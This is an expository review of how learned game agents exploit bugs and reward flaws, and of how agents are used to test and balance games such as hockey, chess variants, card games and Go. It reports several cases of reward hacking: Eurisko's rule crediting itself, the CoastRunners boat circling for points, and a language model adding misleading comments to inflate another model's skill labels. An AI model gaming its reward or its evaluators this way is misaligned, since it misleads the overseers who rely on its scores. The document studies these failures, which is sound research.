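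The first reply is right about the principle, but people knew Lanchester's law long before Eurisko. A real navy needs to know how many small ships it can buy for the price of a large one and how well they would survive, but Traveller's designers made up those numbers. The tournament also restored the winner's fleet to perfect condition after every battle, so nobody had to design for a long campaign. Pournelle's talk suggests that the fleet is useful for prompting discussion, which is a much weaker claim than saying its design is sound.

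### A million points in Q*bert

Eurisko had a person reading its results each morning. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a bug with a much simpler method and no such help. They were testing an evolution strategy from the 1970s on eight Atari games. The method adjusts a neural network that sees the last four screen images and picks a joystick movement. It doesn't try to work out which moves deserve credit for a good result and uses only the total score:

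1. Make 798 copies of the network and add random noise to the 1.7 million numbers in each.
2. Play one game with each copy.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Move the original network towards those 50, with more weight on the higher-ranked ones.

In symbols, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j$$

where $\theta_t$ holds the network's current numbers, $\epsilon_j$ is the noise that produced the $j$-th best copy, $w_j$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes.

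In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. Training produced two odd solutions. In one, the agent collects some points, then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one, so it can repeat the process. This exploits the game's design and doesn't require a software error.

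The other solution does rely on a bug. The agent finishes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. The game does not advance to the second level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happens.

The agent didn't trigger the bug reliably. The researchers replayed the finished network 30 times, with a random pause of up to 30 idle actions at the start of each game, and 22 games ended with a low score. Only one of the three five-hour training runs seems to have found the bug. The runs had average scores of about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100. The first average has a standard deviation of 433,000, which is what eight games near a million and 22 low ones would produce, so even this agent seems to have triggered the bug in only about a quarter of its games. That looks more like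 a memorized sequence that depends on exact timing than like knowledge of how the bug works.

The agent played the Atari home-console version of Q*bert, which is a separate program from the arcade original. A bug in one may not exist in the other, so the experiment isn't evidence of a flaw in the arcade game.

### Surfing on boxes

OpenAI researchers built a hide-and-seek game that turned out to have several flaws (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders get +1 at each moment when all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the reverse. Nobody scores for the first 40% of the game, when the seekers can't move and the hiders can prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but earn nothing directly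 for doing so.

Self-play produced six stages of play:

| Games played (approx.) | Side that changed | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | They build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers | They use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders | They move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
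| 380 million | Seekers | They "surf" on boxes into the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | They lock every box before building |

In the fifth stage, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. Unlike a real person, an agent could move a box while standing on it, because the simulation let it apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. Hiders could counter this by locking all the boxes, but small teams often ran out of time.

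Dharna and colleagues report another exploit in an early version of the game, which had no boundary. Hiders won every time by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the outer wall.

A person might think of using shelters and ramps in a real game of hide-and-seek, so the early stages are the kind of result the researchers hoped for. Surfing is clever too, but it works only because of how they programmed movement. It was also more repeatable than the Q*bert bug. Baker and colleagues found the sequence of stages fairly robust as long as they randomized the layout, and it appeared even when each agent had its own network.

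An agent can also exploit errors that exist only in a copy of a game. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent moved in ways that stopped monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs as they formed. The real game does not have this flaw, and Ha and Schmidhuber warn that a policy that relies on it will fail there.

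In StarCraft II, researchers set up small battles in which each unit was a separate learning agent. Rewards rose during training, but when someone watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and won the battle for them. The researchers changed the boundary to stop this.

### When the scoring is the flaw

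In all of these cases except the Q*bert loop, the agent relied on a flaw in the game's software or rules and usually still achieved the stated goal. A scoring flaw is different because it lets the agent earn many points while failing at the game.

Eurisko also had this problem. It gave each of its rules a worth of up to 1,000, and one new rule quickly reached 999. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat added.

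The best-known modern example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers used in 2016. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean racing well. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets as they came back, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

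In the StarCraft battles, the researchers rewarded agents for the damage they did to enemy health and shields. Shields recover over time for the Protoss, one of the game's races, and the agents learned to let these enemies recover so they could damage them again. If a Protoss unit had 50 points of health and 50 of shield, destroying it would earn 100 points once. Repeatedly stripping its shield and letting it recover would earn 50 points per cycle, so three cycles would earn more than destroying the unit. Rewarding net damage, which subtracts whatever the shield regains, would remove the gain from each cycle.

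NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987 that is extremely hard to win. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning, so researchers usually reward the game's own score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper.

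These agents are good at optimisation, and the boat's timing takes some skill. But their high scores don't show better play, because the scores depend on a gap between what is rewarded and the purpose of the game. The boat comes last by finishing position, and the StarCraft agents' patience is a blunder if the aim is to win battles. A real strategic idea would both raise the score and serve the game's purpose. AlphaGo's strange move, for instance, helped to win a game of Go, and winning was both the program's reward and the purpose of the match.

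This depends on what people agree the game's purpose is. If a CoastRunners leaderboard ranked players by points alone, circling the lagoon would be better than finishing the race, and human players would have to copy it. The 20% margin also compares the agent with people who were presumably trying to win the race, so it is weak evidence of how many points a person could collect by circling there.

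### Do agents with human knowledge avoid exploits?

A person who plays CoastRunners knows without being told that the point is to finish, but the boat agent had no way to learn this. In most of the cases Dharna and colleagues collected, systems trained on large amounts of human text or video did no better, though one might expect them to.

OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent to imitate people in online videos and then improved it with reinforcement learning. Minecraft players make tools from materials they gather, and the agent earned a reward when a new item appeared in its inventory. It found that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, a glitch made the item appear without being made. The agent couldn't use these phantom items, so it collected the reward for a crafting table but had no table on which to make a pickaxe. A second version, trained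 further on the first few minutes of human games, avoided this problem. The researchers think this was because people make their basic tools properly in those minutes.

In a NetHack experiment, researchers used a language model's sense of what progress in the game looks like to create a reward for a separate agent. The agent's task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives between levels 4 and 9. It achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate, but did so without leaving the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which made it hallucinate. Hallucinating players in NetHack see every monster as a constantly changing series of other creatures, so eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked the task counted this as a success.

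Language models have also exploited other models' judgements of their work. In one project, a model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to collect puzzles covering as many combinations of skills as possible. When the collection started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments claiming that simple code needed advanced skills. The second model repeated those claims, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. In an earlier case at OpenAI, a language model rewarded for positive-sounding text learned to steer every story towards a wedding party.

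Dharna and colleagues conclude that models trained on human knowledge "supercharge" the old failures. The cases clearly show that such knowledge doesn't remove the problem, but the evidence that it makes the problem worse is mixed. Earlier methods had never found the hallucination trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance helped their agent explore more of the game. But more training on the right human examples seems to have kept the second Minecraft agent from failing in this way.

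The collection also can't show how common these exploits are, because Dharna and colleagues chose its 26 cases for being surprising. To estimate a rate, researchers need to count how often an exploit appears across repeated runs, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did on a small scale with 30 games of Q*bert.

### Did people find these flaws first?

Some Traveller players found design flaws themselves. The runner-up in 1981 had worked out the heavily armoured missile fleet without Eurisko, and *Note to Self* judges that his fleet would also have beaten all the conventional ones. Housman's draft lists other tricks players were already using, such as robot pilots to get around the limit on human ones. A reader of *Note to Self* recalls searching the construction tables for good deals by hand, with a programmable calculator. Nobody else brought the lifeboat or the ship to kill it to the tournament,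 which slightly disappointed Lenat.

Human experts had no chance to discover most of the other flaws. Nobody had played OpenAI's hide-and-seek before the agents did. NetHack's designers included hallucination on purpose, and the mistake was in the researchers' test for whether the agent had found the Oracle. The boundary problem in StarCraft also came from the researchers' additions to a game that people already knew very well. Q*bert is the most interesting exception because it's a commercial game that many people have played. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call the agent's scores unprecedented, but they compared them with other programs' scores, not human records, so their paper doesn't establish that players had missed the bug.

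Comparing agents with speedrunners would be a harder test. Speedrunners compete to finish games as fast as possible, and some spend years looking for glitches that let them skip parts of a game. Unlike the Q*bert agent, they can usually explain how to repeat a glitch. Many speedrunning communities keep separate records for runs with and without glitches, so they have already had to decide what counts as a fair win.

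Lenat thought Eurisko succeeded because few people had explored the possible Traveller fleets, and those who had were relying on intuitions from real life. The tournaments were in their first year. When he gave Eurisko elementary mathematics, which people have studied for thousands of years, it rediscovered known results but found no powerful new rules specific to the subject. The later cases fit this pattern quite well. Agents are most likely to find a flaw that everyone missed when the software is new or has had few players, which is one reason for game studios to use them as testers before release.

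## Can learned agents test and measure a game's balance?

Before release, a game studio wants testers to visit every place a player can reach, because any of those places may contain a fault. It also wants them to find exploits and traps, and to judge whether a level is too hard or one side too strong. Studios already automate part of this testing with scripted characters, but these usually follow a navigation mesh, a map of routes the developers prepared in advance, so they rarely go anywhere unexpected.

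### Why it helps not to know how to play

Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe early experiments at the publisher Electronic Arts. They built small test levels in the style of a shooting game and planted faults in them. In one level, a wall looked solid but had no collision surface. A scripted character took the long way round, but a learned agent, rewarded for getting closer to a goal and penalized for moving away, soon learned to walk through the wall. Another level had five spots where a player would get stuck, and the researchers could see all five by plotting where agents ran out of time.

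Bergdahl and colleagues argue that an agent's ignorance of how people are supposed to play is useful for testing. A human tester knows that walls are solid and may never try to walk through one. Early in training, an agent bumps into everything, and the reward makes it repeat whatever works. The same ignorance led the CoastRunners boat to circle a lagoon for points, which is the kind of exploit a tester should find. Most of the coverage comes from the training itself. The agents spread evenly over the map at first but kept to a nearly optimal path once trained.

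The researchers also suggest using training time to measure difficulty. Agents needed about 88 million frames to reach 80% of the maximum reward in the level with the missing wall, and 342 million in one with climbing and moving platforms. That ordering is sensible, but the paper doesn't compare it with how hard people found the levels. The researchers planted the faults themselves, so the experiments show that agents can find such faults, but not how many they would find in a finished game.

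### The NHL 26 goalkeeper

EA's hockey study, published in July 2026, used a development version of NHL 26. Whenever the game changes, human testers have to check the goalkeeper for exploits again, and Fuchs and colleagues wanted agents to do some of this work.

The agent controls one forward, who starts near the centre line with only the goalkeeper to beat. It receives the position, speed and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalkeeper, along with its own last eight actions. It uses the same controls as a person with a gamepad, with two sticks and five buttons for feints that draw the goalkeeper out of position. These controls, and the limits on the agent's reactions and stick movements, are meant to ensure that a person could copy whatever it finds. The agent earns rewards for goals, and smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and for taking shots that the game rates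 as promising.

Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two shots. The researchers ran it 20 times from different random starting points, and each run took between 16 minutes and two and a half hours. Nine runs ended with a snapshot (a quick flick of the puck) from the left, and the other eleven with a backhand shot from the right. A studio would have to fix both before this method was likely to find anything else.

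The researchers' own method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains a series of agents and stops paying for old ideas:

1. Train an agent until it scores on 90% of its attempts or stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record the average position of its shots and the most common type of shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of its attempts.
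4. Train a new agent from scratch, with no reward for any strategy that resembles one on the list.

Two strategies resemble each other if they use the same type of shot from within 2 metres. If $Z$ is the list and $z$ is the strategy the agent has just used, the reward is

$$r(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if some } z' \in Z \text{ has the same shot type and } \lVert x_z - x_{z'} \rVert \le 2\text{ m} \\ r_{\text{base}}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

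where $x_z$ is the position of the shot and $r_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary reward. The rule is crude, but a tester who knows hockey and nothing about machine learning can understand it and change the 2 metres to 4.

RAID found both of the earlier patterns and eight more in ten rounds, which took 14 hours on one PC. A run of 30 rounds took 48 hours and added 19 strategies to the list, but only three of those came from the last 11 rounds. Some agents scored without shooting, which surprised the researchers and exposed a bug in their software, which recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot.

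When the researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The agents could still use them because the experiment ran on an outdated version of the game. EA doesn't reveal which six, to avoid helping players exploit the game.

The study is therefore good evidence that agents can find the kind of exploit that matters to a studio, but not that they find exploits humans miss, because people had already found all six. The paper doesn't give the total number of exploits that testers had found, so we can't calculate what share the agents caught. It also doesn't report whether any of the other strategies was an exploit that the testers had overlooked. The study does show a saving in labour, since RAID ran unattended and left a list of candidates for an expert to review, whereas testers had spent hours finding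 such exploits by hand.

RAID is less useful for checking whether a fix worked. Its two runs, which started from different random seeds, found mostly similar strategies, but each found at least one that the other didn't. If an exploit disappears from the list after a fix, the new run may have missed it. Replaying the old agent is also inconclusive, because small changes in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make the agent fail even if the exploit still exists. A person still has to copy the shot and see whether it goes in.

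### Chess under different rules

Measuring a game's balance requires strong players on both sides, not just the one good attacker needed to find an exploit, and a new set of rules has no strong players yet. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) addressed this by training AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, wanted rules that would make years of memorized openings useless.

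For each variant, the program played itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. Left alone it would have played nearly the same game every time, so the researchers had it vary the first ten moves on each side, much as it does in training. They then calculated White's expected score,

$$e = \pi_{\text{win}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_{\text{draw}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{win}}$ and $\pi_{\text{draw}}$ are the probabilities that White wins and draws. A score of 50% means that moving first brings no advantage.

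To estimate what the pieces are worth, Tomašev and colleagues took positions from the fast games and predicted the result from piece counts alone:

$$g(s) = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{d})$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has in position $s$, plus a constant. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ best fit the results. Dividing them by the pawn's weight gives values in pawns.

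| Rules | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Torpedo: pawns may always advance two squares | 56.8% | 54.0% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways: pawns may also step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Self-capture: players may take their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 |

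The values for ordinary chess are close to the textbook ones (3, 5 and 9), which is a reason to trust the values for the variants. Players can also use them to judge trades. For example, trading a knight for two pawns loses about a pawn's worth in ordinary chess but gains slightly in Pawn-sideways.

Torpedo clearly favours White. The effect of removing castling, which moves the king towards a corner and brings out a rook, is less clear. At one second per move, removing it raises White's score by 1.5 percentage points. At one minute per move, the difference is only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 games per variant.

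Draw rates also need careful interpretation. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, reports the probability that a variant really has fewer draws than ordinary chess, given the games played. For four variants, including No castling and Torpedo, this probability was at least 99.9% at one second per move and at least 87% at one minute per move.

Another was the stalemate rule, which many players have argued about. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. Making stalemate a win for the other side cut draws by 2.4% in the fast games and by only 0.8% in the slow ones. Kramnik had expected a bigger effect. His explanation, given in chess24's *AlphaZero, Vladimir Kramnik and reinventing chess*, is that a defender who can't rely on stalemate can usually save the game in some other way. The result is useful because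 a plausible argument about the rules was wrong, and no group of humans had played the variant enough to find out.

An average can also hide a serious imbalance. In Pawn-sideways, White scores just 50.5% overall at one minute per move. But in a small sample of games where Black had to play an opening called the Chigorin Defence, White won every game. Black can avoid that opening, so the variant as a whole stays balanced, but players who like the Chigorin will find it unplayable.

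### Do human games agree?

Thirteen strong young Indian players have since tried chess without castling at a tournament in Chennai, and 89% of their games had a winner (Shah, 2020, *The first ever no castling chess tournament results in 89 decisive games*). The result fits the direction of AlphaZero's prediction, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Each player had five minutes per game plus three seconds per move (ChessBase India, *The first ever no-castling tournament*), and fast games produce more mistakes under any rules. The players also didn't play a matching set of games with castling.

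Results from later no-castling events were mixed. Only one of the four games Kramnik played against Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, in Dortmund had a winner, according to *Anand Beats Kramnik In No Castling Match*. ChessBase's *50 Dortmund Chess Festival* (2023) reports that most games had a winner at a no-castling tournament in the same city two years later.

Tomašev and colleagues call their figures a preliminary guess about human play, and that seems right. Their method is better at ranking variants than at predicting how often people will draw. Even in Torpedo, the most decisive variant, a draw was AlphaZero's most likely result.

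### Adjusting cards and factions

The designer of an unreleased game can change any part of it, whereas chess players may resist new rules. Kim and Wu (2021), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Game Development*, describe how a team at Google balanced Chimera, a prototype card game in which players summon creatures and use them to strengthen a monster. The designers had made two decks that they thought were equally strong, but agents trained by self-play won about 60% of games with one of the decks.

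A creature called the T-Rex seemed to be causing the imbalance. In the game records, it appeared in a large share of wins, and the agents always played it, even where the rules punished them for doing so. The designers doubled the time the T-Rex needed to recover after acting. They also lowered the requirements for evolving, which happened less often than they wanted. After retraining, the T-Rex was no longer dominant, but the stronger deck still won 60% of games.

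The obvious imbalance therefore explained at most part of the difference between the decks. The designers looked again and saw that games were ending before the weaker deck could benefit from its healing spells. They gave both players more health, strengthened healing, increased the penalties for badly placed creatures and narrowed the gap between the best and worst creatures. After these changes, the stronger deck's win rate over a million games fell from 59.1% to 49.8%. The work took days, while Kim and Wu estimate that finding such imbalances through human playtesting can take months. However, the final figures come from games between agents, and the post doesn't report a matching test with people.

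Riot Games compared its agents with live players. *Riot Games and deep reinforcement learning in gaming* (Martinez, 2022) summarizes a company talk about the card game Legends of Runeterra. Riot's agent won 48% of its games against top human players. By playing itself with different decks, it identified the strongest deck, and the designers traced the imbalance to a single card. The agent's results agreed with data from real games in direction, though not necessarily in exact win rates. Anyscale's *Deep reinforcement learning at Riot Games* (2022) adds that designers got a tool for checking balance before releasing new content. Anyscale hosted the talk and sells software for this kind of training, so neither page is an independent assessment.

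More recent projects also let a program choose the changes. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to alter levels, rewarding it as the simulated players' win rates approach a target. The target can be an even split or a deliberate advantage for one side.

*RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models as the players. They receive a rulebook and some strategy advice, without any training on the game itself. The game is a small war between an Empire and Nomads, with 12 adjustable numbers such as damage and the cost of units. A separate optimizer tries settings and looks for the lowest value of

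$$\mathcal{L} = |w_E - 0.5| + |w_N - 0.5| + 0.5\,w_D$$

where $w_E$, $w_N$ and $w_D$ are the shares of Empire wins, Nomad wins and draws. The Empire won 100% of games under the researchers' first settings and 11.3% under another set. After optimization, it won 47.6% of 500 games.

The researchers then changed who was playing. They had a small model and a larger, more capable one, and tuned the rules separately for different pairings:

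| Players used to tune the rules | Players used to test them | Empire wins | Nomad wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large against large | Large against large | 51% | 49% |
| Large against large | Small against small | 53% | 47% |
| Large against large | Large Empire, small Nomads | 81% | 19% |
| Large Empire, small Nomads | Large Empire, small Nomads | 52% | 48% |
| Large Empire, small Nomads | Large against large | 29% | 71% |

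A better player should win more often, so the 81% result doesn't indicate a fault in the rules. The last row is more worrying. The optimizer had made the Nomads stronger to compensate for their weaker player, so they dominated once both players were equally good. The same thing could happen by accident in any game with unequal sides. If one side is easier for an agent to learn, tuning the rules until the agent wins half its games with each side will give human players an unbalanced game.

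In a small human test reported in *RuleSmith*, three participants played 60 games against each other, and the Empire won 53.3%. That fits a balanced game, but with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 65%. The participants also beat the larger model in 48 of 60 games, so the tuning had relied on fairly weak players.

### When an agent's balance isn't a player's balance

An option that is too strong when an agent uses it may do no harm among people who can't carry it out. But a game can also be less balanced when the players are weaker. When AlphaZero had a minute per move instead of a second, White's score in Torpedo chess fell from 56.8% to 54.0%. Kramnik expects White to do better in no-castling chess than in ordinary chess when humans play, because both players will face unfamiliar positions from the start. A designer therefore can't assume that a game will be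 at most as unbalanced between people as it is between agents.

One answer is to build a weaker agent. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* aims for an average human level at Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator, because average players make up most of the community and so decide which teams become popular. A top agent might predict a metagame that only experts see. Akash Saravanan and Matthew Guzdial, who wrote the paper, think a group of agents at different levels would be better still. That would suit Riot, which judges League of Legends characters separately in four skill groups. But a weak agent may not make the same mistakes as weak humans, so designers would still need to compare its games with games played by people.

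Agents of any strength can miss what people dislike. Players of Legends of Runeterra complained about a character called Lee Sin. Steve Rubin, who led design for the live game, said in a question session that Lee Sin had won only about 53% of games before the designers weakened him. According to a summary by the fan site Out of Cards, Rubin thought the bigger problem was that Lee Sin felt bad to play against. The win rates of an agent that plays only to win don't measure that, so a designer relying on them would have seen Lee Sin as slightly strong and might have left him alone.

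Balance measurements from learned agents can also miss what people enjoy. At one minute per move, White scores the same in self-capture chess as in ordinary chess, yet Kramnik found self-capture chess so beautiful that he called it "simply an improved version of regular chess", Doggers reports in *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*. He formed this opinion by looking through AlphaZero's games, so the agent was useful as a source of examples for a human to judge. Equal win rates also don't guarantee an interesting game, since a coin toss would get a perfect score on the formula that *RuleSmith* minimizes. The Chimera designers avoided this problem by also tracking how often players evolved their monsters, which they had decided was the point of the game.

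Which exploits people will abuse is harder to predict, because it depends on what they want and the situations they play in. Someone who is losing an online match may waste time until the opponent gives up, but an agent will look for that tactic only if its simulated opponent can also quit when the other side stalls. The test environment also limits which exploits an agent can find. EA's hockey agent trained alone against the goalkeeper, so it could not have found an exploit that needs a pass to a teammate.

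## What did agents discover in backgammon, Go and chess, and did experts adopt it?

Backgammon, Go and chess have long expert traditions and no known bugs. Reflexes don't matter, and the agent's reward is the result of the game. Go players also corrected the clearest imbalance in their game, Black's advantage from moving first, by giving White extra points. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that this rule became standard in the early 1950s. A surprising move that wins one of these games is therefore more likely to contain a strategic idea than a surprising trick in a new video game, though the move may still depend on an opponent's mistake or on calculation that no person can match.

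### Opening rolls in backgammon

In backgammon, two players race 15 checkers each around a board of 24 points, rolling dice to move. A checker that lands on a point held by a single opposing checker sends that checker back to the start. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program called TD-Gammon. For each roll, it chose the legal move that led to the position its neural network rated highest.

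The network learned through self-play, by the method that gives Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) its title. Instead of waiting for the end of the game, the method moves each estimate towards the one that follows it:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimated result at turn $t$, $w$ holds the network's weights and $\alpha$ sets the step size. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If the network estimates a player's chance of winning at 50% and then at 60% one turn later, the update raises the estimate for the 50% position. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the position one turn before that gets 70% as much weight in the correction. On the last turn, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

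The final version trained on 1.5 million games and was slightly weaker than the best people. In 1998 it lost a 100-game series to the world champion by 8 points. It still changed how experts open the game. With a first roll of 4 and 1, they traditionally moved one checker from the 13 point to the 9 point and another from the 6 point to the 5 point. Players number the points by how far a checker still has to travel. Adding a second checker to the 5 point next turn would make a valuable block, but until then, 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit the lone checker, which then has to travel 20 points again.

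TD-Gammon made the same move with the 4 but used the 1 to separate its two rearmost checkers, moving one from the 24 point to the 23. Tesauro reports that most players switched to this play.

Experts could check the program's evaluations with rollouts, which play the same position to the end many times with different dice and average the results. Tournament experience is a poor substitute, because a player would need about 20,000 games with each of two plays to detect a difference of one percentage point in their win rates. Rollouts aren't fully independent evidence if the same program plays both sides, but its errors will often affect both candidate plays similarly.

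This is a clear case of experts adopting a program's play, though TD-Gammon only changed the ranking of the few sensible ways to play a 4-1 and didn't invent a new kind of move. Backgammon itself probably helped the program learn. Later experimenters replaced Tesauro's learning rule with simple hill climbing, which tries small changes to a network and keeps the ones that win, and still got a competitive player. They largely credited self-play and the dynamics of backgammon. The dice, for instance, lead to varied positions even if the program isn't designed to explore.

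### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Lee had just placed a stone on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo placed the 37th stone of the game diagonally next to it, on the fifth line.

Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opposing stone towards the edge, so the opponent usually gets territory there while the attacker builds strength facing the centre. The opponent's territory is two lines deep if the pressed stone is on the third line and three lines deep if it is on the fourth. Three lines seemed too much to give away. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that players learn from a young age to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

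*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. This estimate had a good basis because AlphaGo had first learned to predict moves from about 160,000 games by strong amateurs. It measured how unusual the move was, not how good it was. AlphaGo chose the move despite its low starting probability because the program's search and estimates of the final result favoured it.

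The quality of the move is harder to establish. Silver calls it brilliant and says it formed a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still presents it as the creative play that showed AI's potential. Both worked on AlphaGo. Among the professionals who commented at the time, Michael Redmond called the move creative and unique. An Younggil found it intriguing but thought Lee's answer was exquisite, and judged that control of the game shifted several times afterwards.

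So move 37 was new to experts and sound enough to win with, but that doesn't show that it won the game or was the only good choice. A stronger program could test this, as in a backgammon rollout, by playing out the position many times after move 37 and after the moves that professionals expected. Silver says that Go players now consider the idea reasonable.

Other odd moves by AlphaGo came from its objective, which was to maximize its probability of winning regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Its move 167 in the same game looked like a plain blunder to commentators, but An suggested reading such moves as a declaration of victory. Unlike a new shoulder hit, a move that gives away unneeded points teaches professionals little.

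### AlphaGo Zero's corner patterns

Go players memorize joseki, standard corner sequences refined over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, developed its own. In Silver's account of its 40 days of training, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the program first discovered the corner patterns that people play, then later dropped some of them in favour of variations that people didn't know. Professionals then studied these variations and made many of them standard.

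AlphaGo Zero was also much stronger than its predecessors. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) reports that AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89 games to 11. Ke said after his defeat that computers had shown humans they were "completely wrong" about Go.

That goes too far, because a program with no human examples wouldn't have arrived at the human corner patterns if they were simply bad. The patterns it dropped may not all be bad either. A program can settle firmly on one of two moves that are about equally good, as AlphaZero's split over the Berlin defence showed in chess. Professional adoption is better evidence for the new patterns, but professionals also follow authority. Beheim gives the example of a popular opening move with a respectable win rate that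 disappeared from professional play shortly after the great player Go Seigen criticized it in 1996.

### Did professionals get better, or just better at copying?

Besides the novelty of professional moves from 1950 to 2021, Shin and colleagues measured their quality. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game, where they expected most learning from AI to take place. For every move, KataGo, a freely available Go program of superhuman strength, chose its own best move and estimated the win rate after each. The index of quality is

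$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (w_{\text{AI}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move leads to a 55% chance of winning and the professional's to 52%, the professional's move scores 97. The whole exercise took 58 billion simulated game patterns.

The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The novelty index is 60 minus the number of the game's first unprecedented move, so a game scores 52 if that is move 8 and 45 if it is move 15. The index normally falls gradually as more games are recorded, but it jumped after AlphaGo.

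In a regression that controls for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points after strong AI arrived and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap in quality between them. These gains are small per move, but they add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

Professionals might have achieved all this by memorizing what their computers played. The researchers tested that explanation in several ways:

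- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game is in a position that nobody has seen before. Quality rose there too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence is no use. These replies also improved.
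- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together these tests make pure rote learning very unlikely, but they are weaker at ruling out copying in smaller pieces. A player who memorizes one new corner pattern can use it in thousands of different games, and the whole-board sequence will be unprecedented in most of them. A move can also come from a program without being KataGo's first choice. Because KataGo scores the moves, anyone who learns to play more like a program will score better. That is reasonable as long as the program is right, but even very strong Go programs have blind spots.

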